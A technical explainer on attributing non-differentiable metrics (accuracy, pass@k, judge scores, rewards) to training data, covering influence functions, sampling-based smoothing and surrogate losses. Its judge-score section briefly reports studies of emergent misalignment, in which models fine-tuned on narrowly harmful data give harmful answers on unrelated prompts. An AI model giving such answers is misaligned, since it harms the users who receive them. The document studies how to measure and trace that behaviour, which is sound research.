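# Training-data attribution for non-differentiable metrics such as accuracy, judge scores and rewards

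## What gradient-based attribution needs from a metric

Training-data attribution is the study of how a trained model's behaviour would differ if an example, or a group of examples, had been missing from its training set or had counted for more. Developers use it, for example, to find mislabelled data or to trace the source of an unwanted behaviour. The approach comes from statistics, where Cook and others worked out in the 1970s and 1980s how far a single data point could move a fitted regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the main tool of that work, the influence function, to modern machine learning.

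Most computationally practical attribution methods use derivatives. They take the gradient of a metric with respect to the model's parameters and use it to estimate how the metric would respond to a change in the training data. Losses and probabilities have gradients, but accuracy, exact match, a judge's verdict and a robot's success at a task have no usable gradient, although these are often the metrics people want to explain.

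### Leave-one-out retraining and the measurement function

The most direct way to measure the effect of one training example is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training again and comparing the two models. Doing this for every example in a training set of n examples takes n extra training runs, which is impractical for nearly every model of interest. Two runs on identical data also produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data differ, so a comparison of two single runs mixes the effect of the missing example with the effect of randomness. One can average over many runs or, as *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does, fix every random choice so that only the data vary.

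Comparing two models also requires a measurement function f, which takes a model's parameters θ and returns a single number, such as the loss (the quantity that training reduces) on one test question or the probability of the correct answer. Ilyas and Engstrom describe a chain in which the learning algorithm turns a list of weights, one per training example, into parameters, and the measurement function turns those parameters into a number. A weight of zero leaves an example out. Attribution means finding an approximation to this chain that goes directly from weights to number and takes little compute.

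The metric is what one cares about, such as accuracy on a benchmark. It can differ from the measurement function, which is what the attribution method works with. Methods based on retraining can always use the metric itself as the measurement function, since they accept any number that can be computed from a model, but methods based on derivatives often cannot.

### The influence function

An influence function replaces the removal of an example with a very small change in its weight. Write ℓ(z, θ) for the training loss on example z, R(θ) for the average loss over all n training examples, and θ̂ for the parameters that minimise R. Now give z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εℓ(z, θ) and the parameters settle at θ̂ + Δ. At a minimum the gradient (the vector of slopes, one per parameter) is zero:

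∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For small ε the shift Δ is small as well, and a first-order expansion is enough. The term ∇R(θ̂) vanishes because θ̂ already minimised R, and the product of ε and Δ is negligible. What remains is

HΔ + ε∇ℓ(z) ≈ 0, hence Δ ≈ −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) · ε

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. The chain rule carries the shift in parameters over to the measurement function:

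df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

This is the influence of z on f. Removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in f is −1/n times the influence. (Published versions differ in sign. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, drop the minus because they count a reduction in loss as positive.)

The factor ∇ℓ(z) describes how the example pulls on the parameters. The pull is weak for examples the model already fits well and strong for those with high loss, so outliers can dominate. H⁻¹ accounts for how tightly the rest of the training set constrains the parameters. The same pull has a small effect in directions the other examples constrain tightly and a large effect in directions they constrain loosely. Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving out H⁻¹ on a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image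 with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

∇f describes how the measured number changes as the parameters change, and it is the only factor that depends on the metric. The other two depend on the training loss, the data and the final parameters. Two measurement functions with the same gradient at θ̂ therefore give identical scores for each training example, even if they behave differently elsewhere. If the gradient at θ̂ is zero, every training example scores zero.

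The computation usually has two steps, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The first, computationally intensive step combines ∇f with the inverse Hessian. The second takes the dot product of the result with the gradient of each training example. The first step only has to be done once for millions of candidate examples, but none of this can start until ∇f is available.

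The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in test loss for a small image network that had not converged, but later work on larger networks was less encouraging. Grosse and colleagues therefore make a narrower claim, that the formula approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to a new weight on z while keeping its outputs and parameters close to their original values, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch.

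### Approximating the rest of the formula, and grading the result

The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is too large to form, let alone invert, and practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead. Gradient similarity leaves it out, so the score is just the dot product of ∇f and ∇ℓ(z). Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Influence* that this common shortcut has had mixed results. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues scaled to models of up to 52 billion parameters, treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's share of the curvature from two much smaller matrices. TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the model as linear around its trained parameters, compresses the gradients with a random projection, solves the resulting small logistic regression, and averages over several models. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments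 and treats the curvature as constant within each. MAGIC differentiates the measurement backwards through every training step to the weights on the data, which gives the exact derivative without using the Hessian. All of these methods need ∇f. In MAGIC, ∇f is the vector that starts the backward pass, and every new measurement needs its own pass through the whole run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce this computation.

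Some methods rank training data without using ∇f, but only by ignoring the metric. Yu and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can find the documents from which a model learned a made-up fact. BM25, a search-engine formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, did well where most gradient-based methods failed. But its ranking depends only on the text of the query, so it would be the same whether one wanted to explain the model's accuracy or its politeness.

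Researchers mostly grade attribution methods with Park and colleagues' linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record f for each model. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded values, averaged over test examples. A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each to even out the randomness.

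*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2, retrained it 400 times, and measured an LDS of 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE and 0.26 for EK-FAC. But exact differentiation can fail over a long training run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over the full run of 30,518 steps, the backward pass overflowed and left 44.7% of the scores without a finite value. With the runaway gradients clipped, the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. Over 100-step windows in a 152-million-parameter model, it was 0.86 to 0.99.

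All these figures are for loss. The LDS compares predicted and actual values of the measurement function, so an LDS of 0.98 for loss is not yet evidence that the same attribution predicts accuracy.

### Why accuracy yields a gradient of zero

When a model answers a test question with its top choice, its correctness depends on the margin, which is the score (or logit) of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The margin varies smoothly with the parameters, but correctness is 1 when the margin is positive and 0 when it is negative. A small enough change in the parameters doesn't change the sign of a nonzero margin, so the derivative of correctness is zero almost everywhere. Where the margin crosses zero, correctness jumps and has no derivative.

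Accuracy still has this problem when it is averaged over many questions. On 1,000 questions, it changes in steps of 0.001 and is flat between them, so using its gradient in the influence formula gives every training example a score of exactly zero. The formula still returns a complete set of scores with no visible sign of failure, but the scores contain no information.

The formula therefore needs a gradient that is nonzero and points towards the changes that matter, which is a slightly stronger requirement than the usual one of differentiability. Accuracy is differentiable at almost every setting of the parameters, but its gradient there is zero. Kowal and colleagues require the behaviour of interest to be differentiable. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write that they can compute influence only on a continuous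 differentiable function, and use cross-entropy loss in place of accuracy. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) comes closer to the actual requirement, noting that the derivation allows any measurement function in principle but that some work better than others in practice.

For example, suppose a classifier chooses between two answers, and its log-odds for the correct answer, log(p/(1−p)), are 0.4 on one test question. It answers correctly, because with two options the correct answer wins whenever its log-odds are positive. Suppose also that five training examples each contribute 0.1 to those log-odds, and that these contributions are additive.

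| Examples removed | Log-odds | Probability of correct answer | Correct? | Change in correctness | Change the derivative predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.599 | yes | – | – |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.574 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.525 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.475 | no | −1 | 0 |

The zero derivative correctly predicts that removing one example has no effect on correctness, but it makes the same prediction for removing all five, which is wrong. Exact leave-one-out retraining has the same defect here, so a better approximation would not help. Retraining without any one of the five examples leaves correctness unchanged, so their individual effects sum to zero. Attribution to the log-odds instead assigns each example a contribution of 0.1, and their sum correctly predicts that removing all five would push the answer past the threshold.

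In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) use this arithmetic to find a small set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. They compute each example's influence on the predicted probability, sort the examples, and add up the effects until the total crosses the decision threshold. They tested a refined version on simple text classifiers by removing the chosen examples and retraining. With word counts as features, this version found a set that flipped the prediction for 78% of movie reviews but only 11% of student essays. Some predictions were so close to the threshold that removing a single example flipped them, so a derivative of zero is wrong there even for one removal.

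Image classifiers are fragile in the same way. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) studied CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images was enough to make the model misclassify the image. They considered predicting correctness directly but chose the margin, partly because correctness doesn't show how confident the model was.

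The pattern also appears in language models that are learning a skill. When Lee and colleagues removed small random subsets from short stretches of training, attribution could predict the changes in loss on held-out arithmetic problems, but before the main rise in ability the number of problems solved changed by only a handful. Removing a whole category of data had a much larger effect on the number solved. When they removed the worked examples, a model that was just acquiring the skill went on to solve none of 200 problems, compared with 148 when they removed an equal amount of random data.

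A jump like this is a bigger problem than a kink. Some training losses, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines, have a kink where the derivative is undefined, but they still have a usable slope on one side of it. Koh and Liang found that influence scores for such a model were inaccurate when they set the derivatives at the kink to zero. When they kept the trained weights but slightly smoothed the kink for the influence calculation, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the real effects on the original loss. The smoothed loss differed from the original only near the kink. Correctness is flat on both sides of its jump, so a smooth replacement has to supply a slope that the metric doesn't have anywhere.

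### Two separate obstacles

People call a metric "non-differentiable" either because it is discrete in the model's output or because its scorer provides no derivative.

Multiple-choice accuracy is non-differentiable only because it is discrete. The scoring rule is simple and fully known, and the model's probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, but the last step selects the most probable answer. Because the correct answer is known, one can skip that step and use the correct answer's probability or margin instead.

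A robot's environment is the opposite case. The robot's actions may be continuous, such as the position of a gripper, but whether it completes the task depends on physics and on a success check with no known formula. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) studies which human demonstrations help or harm a robot's performance. The influence formula can be written with the robot's expected return as f, but it cannot be computed directly, because the return depends on unknown dynamics and an unknown reward function. There is also no recorded correct action at test time whose probability could stand in for success.

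Both obstacles often occur together with language models. When unit tests grade a program or a judge model grades an essay, the text is discrete and the grader returns only a number. Quirke and colleagues give judge-scored behaviour as their main example of an objective that ordinary gradient-based attribution cannot handle. A differentiable grader would not be enough. A reward model is a neural network, so one can differentiate its score with respect to its own internal inputs, but the derivative still cannot pass back through the choice of one word over another.

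Neither obstacle is as final as it looks, because both concern the score of a single output. Suppose the model samples its answer y to a question x with probability p(y | x, θ), and the scorer gives that answer r(y). The expected score is

J(θ) = Σ p(y | x, θ) r(y)

with the sum running over all possible answers. The scores r(y) are fixed numbers here, whatever produced them, and only the probabilities depend on θ. J is therefore smooth wherever the probabilities are. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, state the condition in general form: one can estimate the gradient of an expected score from the score's values alone, even if the score is discontinuous, provided that the probabilities vary continuously with the parameters. Methods that send the derivative through the scorer itself are more restricted. They work only for differentiable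 scorers, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) points out.

In the two-answer example, a model that samples its answer has an expected accuracy of p, about 0.60. The slope of p with respect to the log-odds is p(1−p), or 0.24, so the derivative predicts a fall of 0.024 for one removal and 0.12 for all five. The actual falls are 0.024 and 0.124. Only the metric has changed, from whether the top choice is right to how often a sampled answer is right. Using expected accuracy doesn't help when a model always gives its top choice, because its output jumps from one answer to another just as correctness does.

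The remedy depends on the obstacle. When the correct answer is known, a smooth surrogate can replace the metric. A scorer that returns only numbers requires estimating the gradient from scored samples. Retraining works in either case but takes more compute.

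## Stating the metric exactly before choosing a method

A figure such as "57% on a set of maths benchmarks" leaves open how the model generated its answers, which questions the average covers, whether the metric applies a cutoff to graded scores, and whether the figure comes from one training run or several. Each of these choices can change the number, and some determine whether the metric has a usable gradient. A definition precise enough for attribution might be the probability that an answer sampled at temperature 0.6 is correct, averaged over 500 named questions and over training runs that differ only in their random seed.

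### Greedy or sampled answers

A language model using greedy decoding picks the most probable token (a word or piece of a word) at every step, so it always gives the same answer to the same question. With sampling, the model draws each token at random according to the token probabilities. The logits are divided by the temperature before the draw, so lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most probable tokens.

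Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, tested the same trained models both ways on six maths benchmarks. For models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the two averages were within 1.7 points of each other. For those trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they differed by 12 to 18 points, because greedy decoding often sent the model into repetitive loops that never ended. (The greedy runs also had a lower limit on answer length, 12,288 tokens against 32,768, which may explain part of the gap.)

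The decoding rule also affected which training data looked best. When Jiang and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model on 56 problems, choosing the problems with their method instead of at random raised the score by 0.5 points under sampling and lowered it by 3.6 points under greedy decoding. Neither difference is large compared with the variation between training seeds, but an attribution for one of these metrics may not hold for the other.

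*Entropy Regularization* (2026) reports accuracy under greedy decoding because changing the temperature never changes which token is most likely. Sampled accuracy, by contrast, can change when training only makes a model's most likely answers more likely, so a training example that has only this effect gets credit or blame. Whether that is a flaw depends on how people use the model. If they receive sampled answers, the effect does change how often they get a correct one.

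Sampling gives the metric a nonzero gradient, but the gradient's usefulness depends on the temperature. In the earlier two-answer example, removing five training examples lowers the log-odds of the correct answer from 0.4 to −0.1. Before the removal, the probability of a correct answer at temperature T is 1/(1 + e^(−0.4/T)).

| Temperature | Probability of correct answer before removal | Fall the derivative predicts | Actual fall |
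|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| 0.6 | 0.661 | 0.187 | 0.202 |
| 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.088 | 0.713 |
| 0.05 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 0.880 |

The metric is differentiable in every row, but in the last two rows its derivative poorly predicts the effect of removing five examples. A smooth metric helps only if it is smooth over changes as large as the one being predicted.

Many evaluations use top-p sampling, which discards the least probable tokens before the draw. This brings back small jumps, because a token's probability drops abruptly to zero when it falls outside the permitted set. A reported sampled accuracy is also only an estimate of the underlying probability. *Light-R1* (2025) found that repeated evaluations of the same model differed by more than 3 points with 16 or fewer responses per question, and by about 1 point with 64.

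### Four sources of smoothness

Sampling works because it averages over something random. Suppose an answer is correct when the margin m(θ) is positive, and some random quantity u shifts the margin. Average correctness is then the probability that u exceeds −m(θ). If u has a continuous density g, this average has the gradient

g(−m) ∇m(θ)

which is nonzero wherever the density and the margin's own gradient are. The randomness can come from the model's outputs, the test cases, the parameters or the training run.

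With two possible answers, sampling at temperature T is equivalent to adding bell-shaped noise of width T to the log-odds. Long outputs have no single log-odds margin, but the expected score E[r(y)] of a sampled output still has a gradient, the sum of r(y) ∇p(y | θ) over all outputs, because the scores r(y) are constants. For right-or-wrong scoring, the expected score is the probability of a correct response (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025, *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*).

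Accuracy on 1,000 fixed images changes in steps as the model's parameters change, but accuracy over the whole population of images a classifier might be given can change continuously. A small change in the parameters moves the decision boundary slightly, so only a small share of the images crosses it. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) gives conditions under which this holds. The model's score must vary smoothly from input to input, with a nonzero slope at the boundary, and no positive share of the population may lie exactly on the boundary.

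The gradient of population accuracy is then the density of cases at margin zero multiplied by the average gradient of the margin among those cases. Cases the model gets right or wrong by a wide margin contribute nothing. A finite test set has almost no cases at exactly zero, so an estimate has to include cases near zero, which amounts to using a surrogate. The argument is also weaker for language, because written questions do not form a continuum.

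**Noise added to the parameters.** Let F(θ) be any metric, including greedy accuracy, and let ε be a vector of standard normal noise. The smoothed metric and its gradient are

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

∇F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) explains that the smoothed metric is differentiable even when F is not. Evolution strategies, the family of training methods behind *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), use gradients of the smoothed metric because computing them requires only the values of F. The drawback for attribution is that each draw of ε requires evaluating another whole perturbed model.

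*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) shows that, for a smooth objective, the bias from smoothing grows with the square of the noise size σ, which favours a small σ. But if σ is very small, smoothed greedy accuracy still has nearly flat steps. The choice of σ is therefore part of the metric's definition and should be reported.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use nearby parameters in a way that needs no gradient of the metric. They replace the single trained model with a cloud of parameter settings around it, in which settings with lower total training loss are more probable. If example i counts with weight β_i in that total, the probability of a setting w is proportional to exp(−Σ β_i ℓ_i(w)), apart from a term that keeps the cloud near the trained model. Differentiating the average of the metric f over the cloud with respect to β_i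 gives

−Cov(ℓ_i(w), f(w))

A training example scores highly when the settings that fit it well also tend to do well on the metric. To compute the scores, one draws settings from the distribution, records the metric and each training example's loss at every draw, and computes the covariance of each example's loss with the metric.

In principle, the metric f could be greedy accuracy, although Kreer and colleagues focus on the loss of a query example. Their method avoids the compute-heavy preparation that EK-FAC needs, but it requires running the model on all the relevant training and test examples for each sampled set of weights. For neural networks, it is also difficult to draw representative samples from the distribution of weights, and there is no settled rule for how wide to make that distribution.

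*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) treats a training run as one draw from a distribution over models, and studies how that distribution changes when an example is removed from the training set. Most other attribution work treats the variation between training runs as a nuisance. The result depends on how one compares the two distributions. One can compare their means, their variances or their Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

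The most influential example can depend on which of these comparisons is used. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions far more variable from run to run. The usual LDS reflects only the mean, so it would not measure that increase in variability.

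For a right-or-wrong metric, the mean is the share of training runs that produce a model with the correct answer. This share can change gradually as the data change, even though each model is either right or wrong. Averaging influence scores over several seeds does not capture the change, because the gradient of correctness is zero in each model, so the average is zero too. Capturing it requires the derivative of the mean, which here differs from the mean of the derivatives.

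Influence functions can also be used without the metric's gradient, ∇f. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the loss, adding (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) to the parameters of each trained model gives an approximate sample of the models that training without z would produce. Their proof covers losses with many minima. One could then run the shifted models and count their correct answers. However, this requires a separate inverse-Hessian step for every example or group of interest, whereas the ordinary method needs only one per metric, so it suits a few large groups better than millions of single examples.

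Removing a single example also barely changes the distribution, so it takes many runs to see the difference. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the poor record of influence functions on leave-one-out tests largely to this. A conference poster by Mlodozeniec and Reid on the same work adds that distributional scores were better for pruning the training data of vision transformers than scores computed with all the randomness fixed.

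### Several attempts at each question

A metric can be smooth and still need a different attribution from a closely related one. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, all k fail with probability (1−p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k, with derivative k(1−p)^(k−1)

The derivative is the weight on each question's ∇p in the gradient of the metric. For pass@1 it is always 1. For majority voting with 11 samples, at least 6 of which must be correct, it is 2,772 p⁵(1−p)⁵.

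| Chance that one sample is correct | Weight in pass@1 | Weight in pass@10 | Weight in an 11-sample vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.1 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.9 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | below 0.001 | 0.016 |

Pass@10 thus depends mostly on hard questions. If the model gets a question right half the time, it will almost certainly succeed within ten attempts, so there is little to gain. Questions the model almost never gets right have the largest weight, but their p is hard to move. The slope of pass@10 with respect to the log-odds of p is 10p(1−p)^10, which peaks when p is 1/11.

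For a single question, changing k in pass@k does not change the ranking of training examples. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, point out that the pass@k gradient for one question is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a nonnegative number, so every influence score changes by the same factor. Changing k can change the ranking when the metric is averaged over questions. Suppose a training example raises pass@1 from 0.50 to 0.52 on one question and lowers it from 0.100 to 0.095 on another. Average pass@1 rises by 0.0075, but to first order average pass@10 falls by about 0.0095.

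Barakat and colleagues prove that this can happen to whole training updates, with pass@k rising while pass@1 falls. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) reports the same pattern in Mistral-7B fine-tuned on maths problems with a loss designed for pass@64. Pass@64 was 67.6%, compared with 59.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and pass@1 was 13.5%, compared with 15.8%. The standard errors are about 2.2 and 1.6 points respectively, so the evidence is stronger for the rise in pass@64 than for the fall in pass@1.

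One way to attribute pass@k is to estimate p and multiply each question's gradient by the weight above. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) instead transforms the rewards of a batch of samples so that an ordinary reward-based gradient estimator estimates the gradient of pass@k. It also extends this method to the best score among k graded attempts.

Voting concentrates the weight on questions where the vote is close. As the number of votes grows, the result again approaches a step function, as it does when the temperature falls. When there are many possible wrong answers, the threshold depends on the most likely one. In Ousherovitch and Tewari's example, a correct answer with probability 0.35 should usually win if no wrong answer has a probability above 0.1. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs sets of questions that each have a single-sample accuracy of 75%, but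 extra votes raise accuracy on some sets, lower it on others and leave it unchanged on others. An attribution of single-sample accuracy is therefore not a reliable guide to voted accuracy.

### Cutoffs on a judge's score

A metric that applies a cutoff to each judge score can still have a gradient. The expected share of sampled outputs that score below 3 is the expected value of a reward that equals 1 below 3 and 0 otherwise, which is smooth for the same reason as expected accuracy. The metric becomes a step function when the cutoff is applied after averaging, for example if a developer labels a model "safe" when fewer than 5% of its outputs are harmful. In that case, attributing the percentage is better than attributing the label.

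The choice between a cutoff and a mean still affects the result. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 prompts, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9. They report the share of answers scoring below 3, but their gradient weights each answer by its score minus the average for that prompt, so it tracks the mean score instead.

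A training example that moved answers from 9 to 5 would lower the mean but leave the share below 3 unchanged. The mismatch seems to have done little harm here, because the retraining results were qualitatively the same with slightly different cutoffs and with the mean.

Some studies combine two cutoffs. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Under this rule, training data that made harmful answers incoherent would appear to reduce misalignment. Kowal and colleagues use a trait score from 0 to 100 that preserves small differences by averaging the judge's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

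In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) constructed 14 changes that stretched a judge's scores towards or away from the pass/fail cutoff without moving any across it. None changed the pass/fail verdicts, but all 14 were visible with three grades. An attribution based on pass/fail verdicts would give zero to training data that had such an effect, so Cole's advice to keep at least three grades is useful for attribution too.

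### Choosing a method

Once the metric is precise, the choice of method depends mainly on the form of the answer and the number of data groups to compare. Knowing the correct answer is not always enough to construct a differentiable surrogate for the metric. If a model writes out its reasoning before a short final answer, the probability of that answer depends on the reasoning. This probability is easy to differentiate for a single chain of reasoning, but expected accuracy averages over all the chains the model might write, so such tasks usually need sampling.

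Retraining works for any metric, but the number of models you must train depends on how finely you divide the data. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filtering experiment. According to Park and colleagues, scoring every example separately by retraining on random subsets may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

| Situation | Method | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
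| Short answer, known in advance | Differentiate a smooth surrogate, such as the correct answer's log-odds | Low: one gradient of the surrogate, plus the usual influence computation | The surrogate and the metric respond to different training examples |
| Free-form output with a scorer | Estimate the gradient of the expected score from samples | Moderate: many outputs per prompt, each with a score and a gradient | Noise hides the effect, especially when nearly all outputs get the same score |
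| Small model, or only a few data groups | Retrain without each group and measure the metric itself | High: several training runs per group | Variation between seeds is larger than the group's effect |

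## Smooth surrogates for accuracy when the correct answer is known

For a multiple-choice question or a factual question with a one-word answer, one can build a surrogate for accuracy directly from the probability p that the model assigns to the correct answer. Several such surrogates are common, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give each test question.

### Five surrogates and their weights

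Write z_c for the logit of the correct answer and z_j for the logits of the wrong ones. The five surrogates are:

- log-probability, log p, which is the usual cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed
- probability, p, which is the expected accuracy of an answer sampled at temperature 1
- log-odds, s = log(p/(1−p))
- margin, m = z_c − max z_j
- a smoothed step, σ(m/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function and τ is a temperature

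The smoothed step replaces the jump in correctness from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. Most of the rise happens within a few multiples of τ of a zero margin, and the curve approaches the original jump as τ shrinks.

The first three surrogates depend on the parameters only through s, so the chain rule shows how they compare. Since p = σ(s), the slope of p with respect to s is p(1−p). Dividing by p gives the slope of log p, which is 1−p. Hence

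∇ log p = (1−p) ∇s

∇p = p(1−p) ∇s

The factor in front of ∇s is the weight the surrogate puts on a question. For log-odds, this weight is 1. With two possible answers, the margin equals the log-odds, so the margin's weight is also 1 and the smoothed step's weight is q(1−q)/τ, where q = σ(s/τ).

| Surrogate | Weight | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.45 | At p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 1−p | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
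| Expected accuracy | p(1−p) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoothed step, τ = 0.1 | q(1−q)/τ | about 0 | 1.04 | about 0 |

Log-probability gives the most weight to questions the model gets badly wrong. Expected accuracy gives the most weight to questions near p = 0.5, and a sharp smoothed step gives almost no weight to any others. Log-odds weights all questions equally, including those the model will almost certainly get right or wrong however the training data changes.

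As with pass@k, the choice among log p, p and the log-odds can change the ranking of training examples only when the metric averages over several questions. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is of limited use for comparing them, because researchers compute it separately for each test question and it uses only ranks. The three surrogates rise and fall together, so a method will get nearly the same LDS for all of them, even if they lead to very different attributions of average accuracy.

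With more than two possible answers, the margin and the log-odds come apart. The log-odds can be written as

s = z_c − log Σ exp(z_j)

with the sum over all wrong answers. Its gradient therefore involves every wrong answer in proportion to its share of the wrong probability, whereas the margin involves only the strongest one. A training example that makes an unlikely wrong answer slightly less unlikely lowers the log-odds but leaves the margin alone. The sign of the log-odds is also no longer a reliable test of correctness. If the correct answer has probability 0.34 and three wrong answers have 0.22 each, the model's top choice is correct and the margin is 0.44, but the log-odds are −0.66. For greedy accuracy with many options, the margin is therefore the better quantity to put inside the smoothed step.

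### An example in which the ranking reverses

Consider two test questions, each with two possible answers. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 on the first question and 0.45 on the second, so its top choice is wrong on both. Training example A raises the log-odds of the correct answer by 1.0 on the first question and has no effect on the second. Training example B raises the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.5 on the second question and has no effect on the first. The effect predicted by the derivative is each rise multiplied by the question's weight.

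| Surrogate | Effect of A | Effect of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.98 | 0.275 | A |
| Log-odds | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |
| Expected accuracy | 0.020 | 0.124 | B |
| Smoothed step, τ = 0.1 | about 0 | 0.52 | B |

Only training example B turns a wrong answer into a right one. It raises the probability of the correct answer to the second question from 0.45 to 0.57, while A raises it for the first question from 0.02 to 0.05. The loss and the log-odds both improve more with A, so someone using either to find which data raised accuracy would credit the wrong example.

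Expected accuracy is still not the best surrogate for every purpose. If the training set contains four examples like A and their effects on the log-odds add up, together they raise the log-odds of the first question from −3.89 to 0.11, and the probability of a correct answer from 0.02 to 0.53. The derivative of p predicts a rise of only 0.08 in that probability, because it uses the slope at p = 0.02 for the whole change. The log-odds scores predict the combined shift exactly, but they aren't enough on their own to tell that the shift is just large enough to change the answer.

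To predict the effect of a whole group of training examples, one can combine log-odds and probabilities. The method attributes the log-odds of each test question separately, sums the group's scores, and adds the total to the question's current log-odds. It then converts each result to a probability with the sigmoid and averages over questions. This assumes that effects add up in log-odds, which is usually more plausible than assuming that they add up in probabilities, since probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. The method needs a separate inverse-Hessian step for every test question, whereas the gradient of an average needs only one.

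### Smoothed hinges, margins and log-odds

The surrogates in the attribution literature mostly come from other considerations than which questions count towards accuracy.

Koh and Liang needed a smooth function because of the training loss. If s is now the model's score for the correct side, the hinge loss is max(0, 1−s), and their smoothed version of it is

SmoothHinge(s, t) = t log(1 + exp((1−s)/t))

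which approaches the hinge as t goes to zero. Its slope is −σ((1−s)/t), a smoothed step of the kind above. The correlation of 0.95 reported earlier came from removing each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, with t = 0.001, and it was still 0.91 at t = 0.1.

The unsmoothed version failed because of the Hessian. The hinge consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, however close an example is to it. The only curvature left in the Hessian comes from the penalty on large weights, so the formula overestimates the effect of removing an example.

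This result is encouraging for smoothing in general, but it only partly applies to accuracy. The hinge has the slope advantage noted earlier. Training a support vector machine also typically leaves some examples exactly at the hinge's kink, where even a very sharp smoothed function has plenty of curvature, but test questions do not gather at a margin of zero in this way.

Ilyas and colleagues give statistical reasons for using the margin instead of correctness. They predict a model's output on a test image with a linear regression on the list of training images it saw. They object that correctness discards information about confidence, as mentioned earlier, and that least-squares regression is not designed for an outcome that is only ever 0 or 1. Also, on more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, either all their models were right or all were wrong, so there was no variation in correctness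 for the regression to explain.

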